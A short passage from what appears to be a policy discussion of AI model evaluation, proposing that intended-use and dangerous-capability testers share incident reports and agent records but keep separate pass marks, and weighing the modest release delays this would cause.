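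It seems better for the two groups of testers to share evidence but make separate decisions. Both could use the same incident reports and, where security allows, the same records of what agents did. Both should test whether a model stays within its authorised scope, with intended-use testers doing so under normal conditions and dangerous-capability testers doing so with safeguards off. Each group would keep its own pass mark, and good results on one kind of test could not make up for a failure on the other. Developers would have to pass both, so some useful products would be released later. The delay should be modest if product makers don't have to repeat the developer's tests.
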